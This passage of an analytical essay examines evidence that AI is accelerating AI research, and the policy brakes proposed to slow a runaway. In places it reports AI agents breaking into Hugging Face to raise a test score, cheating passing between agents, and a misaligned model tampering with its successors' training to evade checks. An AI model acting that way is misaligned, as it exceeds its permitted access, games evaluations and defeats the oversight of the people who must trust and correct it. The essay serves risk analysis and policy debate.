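The split depends on how far research compute rose above its earlier trend. Tadepalli infers a proportional rise from Anthropic's incentives. But chips are scarce, and a company that moves them to research must take them from training or paying customers. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and Anthropic only tripled its research compute relative to trend, AI's share would be about 58 per cent. The public evidence does not settle how much research compute rose. Bot Mutiny reports that METR did not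 verify how Anthropic allocated its compute, and that Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety work midway through the assessment.

Extra research compute would also lower Cotra's tenfold figure. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to speed up 6.25-fold if compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5-fold if compute rises with it.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments, and both should be credited to AI. But the third claim is about what happens when nobody adds chips, so Tadepalli's division is the right one for it. On a logarithmic scale, 44 per cent of a doubling is a speed-up of only about 1.36 times.

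Chips bought with AI revenue are harder to classify, because that revenue forms a loop of its own. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. An accelerating loop could produce this pattern, but so could a change in each company's share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate climbs towards tenfold as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up.

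### Code, surveys, timed work and discoveries

Anthropic's best-known evidence of a speed-up is that code merged per contributor rose eightfold from 2021–2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026) tries to convert the eightfold rise in code into a speed-up of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI does not help with the other half, then in the simplest model the speed-up is the square root of that rise, or 2.83.

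The overall gain stays between about 2.75-fold and 3.1-fold whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend their time on other things, so an eightfold rise in code output implies that AI makes coding at least 23 times as fast. If they are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all day coding, and a fourfold speed-up of coding is enough to produce the same rise.

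Kwa also gives figures for the two previous quarters. The table's estimates of the effect on software progress in those quarters come from taking the square root of each figure, as before, and then using Greenblatt's equation, assuming research compute stayed on its old path.

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher speed-up | Effect on software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
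| First of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The table appears to support the second claim as well as the first, but the amount of code people write can overstate how much AI speeds them up. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this with a middle value of 1.83, allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and gets a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, such as a chart of every dependency in a project, and some may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on a speed-up of about 2.5, and says that others at METR disagree.

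Code that works can still be of poor quality. METR found that open-source maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench. This also matters for the index, because most benchmarks score only what a program can check.

Kwa's and Cotra's estimates are far apart. In Kwa's simplest model, a tenfold speed-up would require 100 times as much code, or eight times as much code and a 12.5-fold speed-up of everything else a researcher does. The models improved between Kwa's figures in the spring and Cotra's in the autumn, but probably not by enough to close the gap. A rise in research compute of the kind Tadepalli describes could close much of it.

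Staff surveys are closer to Cotra's figure. Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold in March 2026, before the informal reports of twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, on a straightforward reading, even the fourfold figure means Anthropic would be as well off without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

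METR's trial in early 2025 had shown how wrong such answers can be. Experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but it stopped giving reliable results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial would have understated the benefit.

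A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant was randomly assigned a model and had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This is the cleanest evidence for the second claim because the better model was assigned at random and the task stayed the same. But it is a small pilot on a single task with an obvious score. METR also counted only active human work, so the result does not show how much of a real project's time would still be spent waiting for experiments to finish.

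Public discoveries provide evidence of any acceleration that AI companies cannot redact. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Algorithms are the most relevant, because a better one can be used directly in AI development, while a new theorem usually is not. Counts of discoveries also rise when more people look for them. The study predates that autumn's Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

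### If the company stopped adding people and chips

None of these measurements tests the third claim directly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that forecast is for a company that is still hiring and buying chips. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which in Greenblatt's equation multiplies annual research input by about 1.6 without any help from AI.

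The most dramatic forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. Cotra expects researchers to get even faster as AI improves, and writes that a naive extrapolation would then predict superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's internal figures, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend trends from a period when every input was growing.

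Cotra's third step describes an obstacle to compounding. If ideas get harder to find while staff and chips stay fixed, AI's contribution must keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates only if the product of their three factors is above 1. With their other inputs unchanged, a tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 index points would give a product of about 0.94, and Kwa's 2.5-fold gain would give about 0.37.

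## Why a runaway would be dangerous and what could slow it

A feedback loop too weak to sustain its own acceleration could still be dangerous. Ord studies the most explosive kinds of growth but ends by warning that AI research could become dangerously fast without any of them. If AI made progress ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

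Ord gives four reasons to fear faster progress. None requires growth to infinity, and only one depends much on whether growth is faster than exponential.

### Four arguments for danger

AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, discussion inside the company and the public response. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the law is two years out of date when it takes effect. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the law would be behind by what now counts as 20 years of progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Even a constant speed-up would cause this lag, without any further acceleration.

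AI has helped research most where a computer can check the answer, and no program can check whether a system is trustworthy. AI will therefore probably speed up safety research less than capabilities research, which weakens the usual objection that it can speed up both. Even if it helped both equally, so that safety fell no further behind on the technical side, legislatures and boards would speed up much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research "nebulous". He doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI.

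If capability rose in larger jumps from one system to the next, developers would lose the chance to learn from lesser harms. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, and later said that developers might have to pace AI. A company that skipped several levels of ability might get its first warning of this kind from a far more capable system.

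If progress became ten times faster, a developer releasing a model every six months would put five years' worth of progress at the old pace into each one. The developer could avoid such large jumps by releasing a model every 18 days, which would keep each step at its old size. But if a harm took three months to come to light, the developer would have released five more models by then. This argument, too, depends only on faster growth.

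A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could corrupt its successors. If it did most of the work on the next model, it could tamper with the training data or code, and the next model could do the same. The risk depends on how much of the work people or independent programs check and on how many generations there are, and hardly at all on the growth rate. If tampering had a 2 per cent chance of getting past the checks in each generation, the chance of at least one success would be 10 per cent after five generations and 64 per cent after 50.

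To corrupt another model deliberately, the system would need lasting aims, a way to hide them and a reliable method of instilling them in that model. Human researchers do not have such a method, and Salib's argument that a machine might fear its own successor also applies here. But faults can pass from one model to another without any plan, as cheating did between agents.

A lead of a few months could become decisive. When growth is faster, the same lag in months means a bigger relative gap in ability, so accelerating growth keeps widening the gap. Suppose two companies follow the r = 2 curve three months apart. When the leader is a year from the date at which the equation reaches infinity, its AI is 1.25 times as able as its rival's. With three months to go it is twice as able, and with one month to go, four times. Faster-than-exponential growth strengthens this argument most, and does so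 long before any infinity. The main objection is that discoveries leak to rivals, as they have so far. A lead in AI research also takes time to become military or economic power, because factories and armies change more slowly than software.

### The September 2026 warning and its opponents

In September 2026, prominent researchers warned in a white paper that a year's worth of advances might take only weeks. They included Geoffrey Hinton and other winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). A year's progress in four weeks would be 13 times the normal pace, whereas METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace.

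The authors want governments to see how far companies have automated AI research, to have ways of slowing or pausing it, and to prepare for its effects. They suggest mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. They say an explosion is far from certain, because scarce compute, diminishing returns, long training runs or tasks that resist automation could prevent one. They argue for acting early because there may be no time left to act "once an intelligence explosion begins". That argument can hold even if an explosion is unlikely, provided that the preparations are a small burden compared with the possible harm.

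Some opponents of slowing down argue that delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Amodei still concludes that progress must slow so that work on the risks can keep up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, and cites new treatments and better defence against cyberattacks. These benefits are a reason not to delay, but they don't make any of the four dangers less likely.

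Others expect the pace to stay manageable. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says people have for years used AI models to help build the next ones. He says experiments in which AI trains AI have brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and says building fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

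Evidence from the wider economy gives Thickstun's side some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The economists add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI considerably even if the research loop became strong enough to accelerate. This is a good reason to expect a delay between a laboratory breakthrough and a transformed economy. But it offers little protection against harms that don't depend on businesses adopting AI, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, for which the agents needed only a network connection.

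### Money, chips and rivals

Outside the laboratory, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the one inside research and get three channels:

- **Research:** the loop between algorithms and capability described earlier.
- **Money for training:** more capable AI raises income, which buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
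- **Money for research:** the income also buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

If the strengths of the three channels add up to more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The condition assumes that 1 per cent more income adds 1 per cent more compute and data each year.

The economists' calibration put the research channel at 0.56. If AI gains 12 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index while a company's revenue triples, which is roughly how fast revenue has been growing, then revenue rises by about 10 per cent per point. That gives the training channel a strength of about 0.6, so the two channels together already exceed 1. But this assumes that better models caused all the revenue growth, when some of it comes from customers who have only just discovered the existing ones. If better models caused half of it, the two channels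 would add up to about 0.86, and whether the total exceeded 1 would depend on the third channel.

Cunningham and colleagues note that income can mean either one company's revenue or the output of a whole economy. The company version is easier to satisfy because one company can take customers from its rivals and buy more chips without raising chip prices much, which an entire industry cannot do. The economists consider it self-evident that the company version of the loop is already operating, while AI's measured contribution to economic output remains small.

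The laboratories fund most of their spending with money from investors who expect future returns, rather than with current revenue, so compute can grow faster than income for a while. That growth could also end quickly if investors lost confidence, which would slow a runaway without anyone having planned it.

Competition keeps companies reinvesting the money. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

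The dilemma depends on what each company believes about its rivals. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives an example. If a company thinks that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well in its own hands and 60 per cent in a rival's, stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely. Every company can reason this way, but they cannot all be right. A company that expected disaster whoever won would lose this incentive to continue, and Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

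Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. But this works best for practices that barely slow a company down, because a rival that copies a slowdown gives up part of what it is competing for.

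### Where a brake can act

A brake on AI provides negative feedback only if it tightens as AI speeds up.

The simplest design is a rule that takes effect when progress reaches a certain speed. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, set the threshold at two years' worth of growth in effective training compute, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, within one year. Crossing it called for stronger security, which slows the loop only if the company has to wait until that security is in place. Such a rule also depends on measuring the speed of the whole loop accurately. METR's range for Anthropic includes values below and above a doubling, although METR used a later baseline.

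If generation times were reported, regulators could see which part of the loop was getting faster, though reporting would not slow anything either. Ord would give priority to the times for pretraining and for training on tasks that a computer can check. Ord also lists stronger measures, including a limit on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability.

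#### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

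The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The model assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the delayed run can use the better methods developed in that time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 13 per cent in six weeks.

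The delay mainly deprives Anthropic of the new model's help with research. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, getting it six weeks late would set research back about two and a half days. This is only a rough illustration of the size of the estimate, and the project's model is more detailed. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, because six weeks can be a large part of a lead over a rival and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may matter more for the security and alignment work done in the meantime, but outsiders cannot yet judge that work.

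#### Keeping new models out of research

Anthropic's 14-day wait acts on the link from a finished model back to research. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and in a passage that Gould and Bostock (2026) quote in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calls the wait "a control rod". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

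The comparison of a fixed wait to a control rod is fair because the wait slows research more when progress is faster. Suppose research speed depends entirely on the best model the company may use. The table shows research speed with a wait as a share of the speed with the newest model.

| Time for AI's help to double | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 89% |
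| 3 months | 90% | 63% |
| 1 month | 73% | 25% |
| 1 week | 25% | 0.3% |

The wait barely slows research moving at an ordinary pace, but it would make weekly doublings almost impossible to sustain. It would also rule out growth to infinity in a finite time, under the conditions of Li and colleagues' proof.

The forecast delays are short because, during a wait, research continues on the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait postpones full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and Gould and Bostock find that it postpones superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two". The forecasts all come from versions of one model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

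Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation that assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

Developers also improve models continuously, so a law would have to define when the waiting period starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version's weights. Developers could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. The proposal would let training continue during the wait, partly because banning it would let unused algorithmic improvements pile up.

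#### Limits on the size of the next step

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable the next model may be. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits in November, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

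This could work as true negative feedback, since faster progress would bring a company to the next limit sooner. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to using perplexity as the measure because it reflects only pretraining. It misses what models gain from later trial-and-error training, so a limit on perplexity would push developers to do more of that training instead, and the loop would speed up there.

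Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related scheme, in which a company halts if outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. If capability doubled every month and the auditors took three months, the company could have a system eight times as capable by the time they decided. Westover also thinks that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure could turn the audit into a formality.

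#### Caps on research compute

Lifland and Westover's group prefers to limit the compute that companies use for AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill that would let the largest developers use only a set percentage of their compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. The bill would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

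In Greenblatt's equation, halving research compute slows software progress by about 27 per cent if the amount of labour stays the same. If AI does all the research on those same chips, halving the compute also halves the labour, and progress slows by 50 per cent. A cap on research compute therefore has more effect as AI automates more of the research, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous.

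But a percentage cap allows research to grow with the company's total stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a company that had to halve its research share would regain its old amount of research compute in seven months. It could also use the chips it took out of research to serve paying customers, and spend the revenue on more chips. A cap that slows the research loop could therefore strengthen the economic one, unless the permitted percentage kept falling.

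#### Braking together

A company that applied any of these brakes alone could fall behind. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, the company reasons that a laboratory that paused while its rivals continued would lose ground without achieving its wider safety aims. Anthropic therefore wants a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries join it and can verify one another's compliance. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) reports that the company pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that Anthropic's proposal was not a genuine call to slow down.

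Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against that view, but voluntary delays are hard for others to plan around. After an earlier round of slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Who must take part in a slowdown depends on how long it has to last. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. If a year of extra care is enough, American rules might provide most of it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and so wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while their government negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, since it might let authoritarian states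 build powerful AI first.
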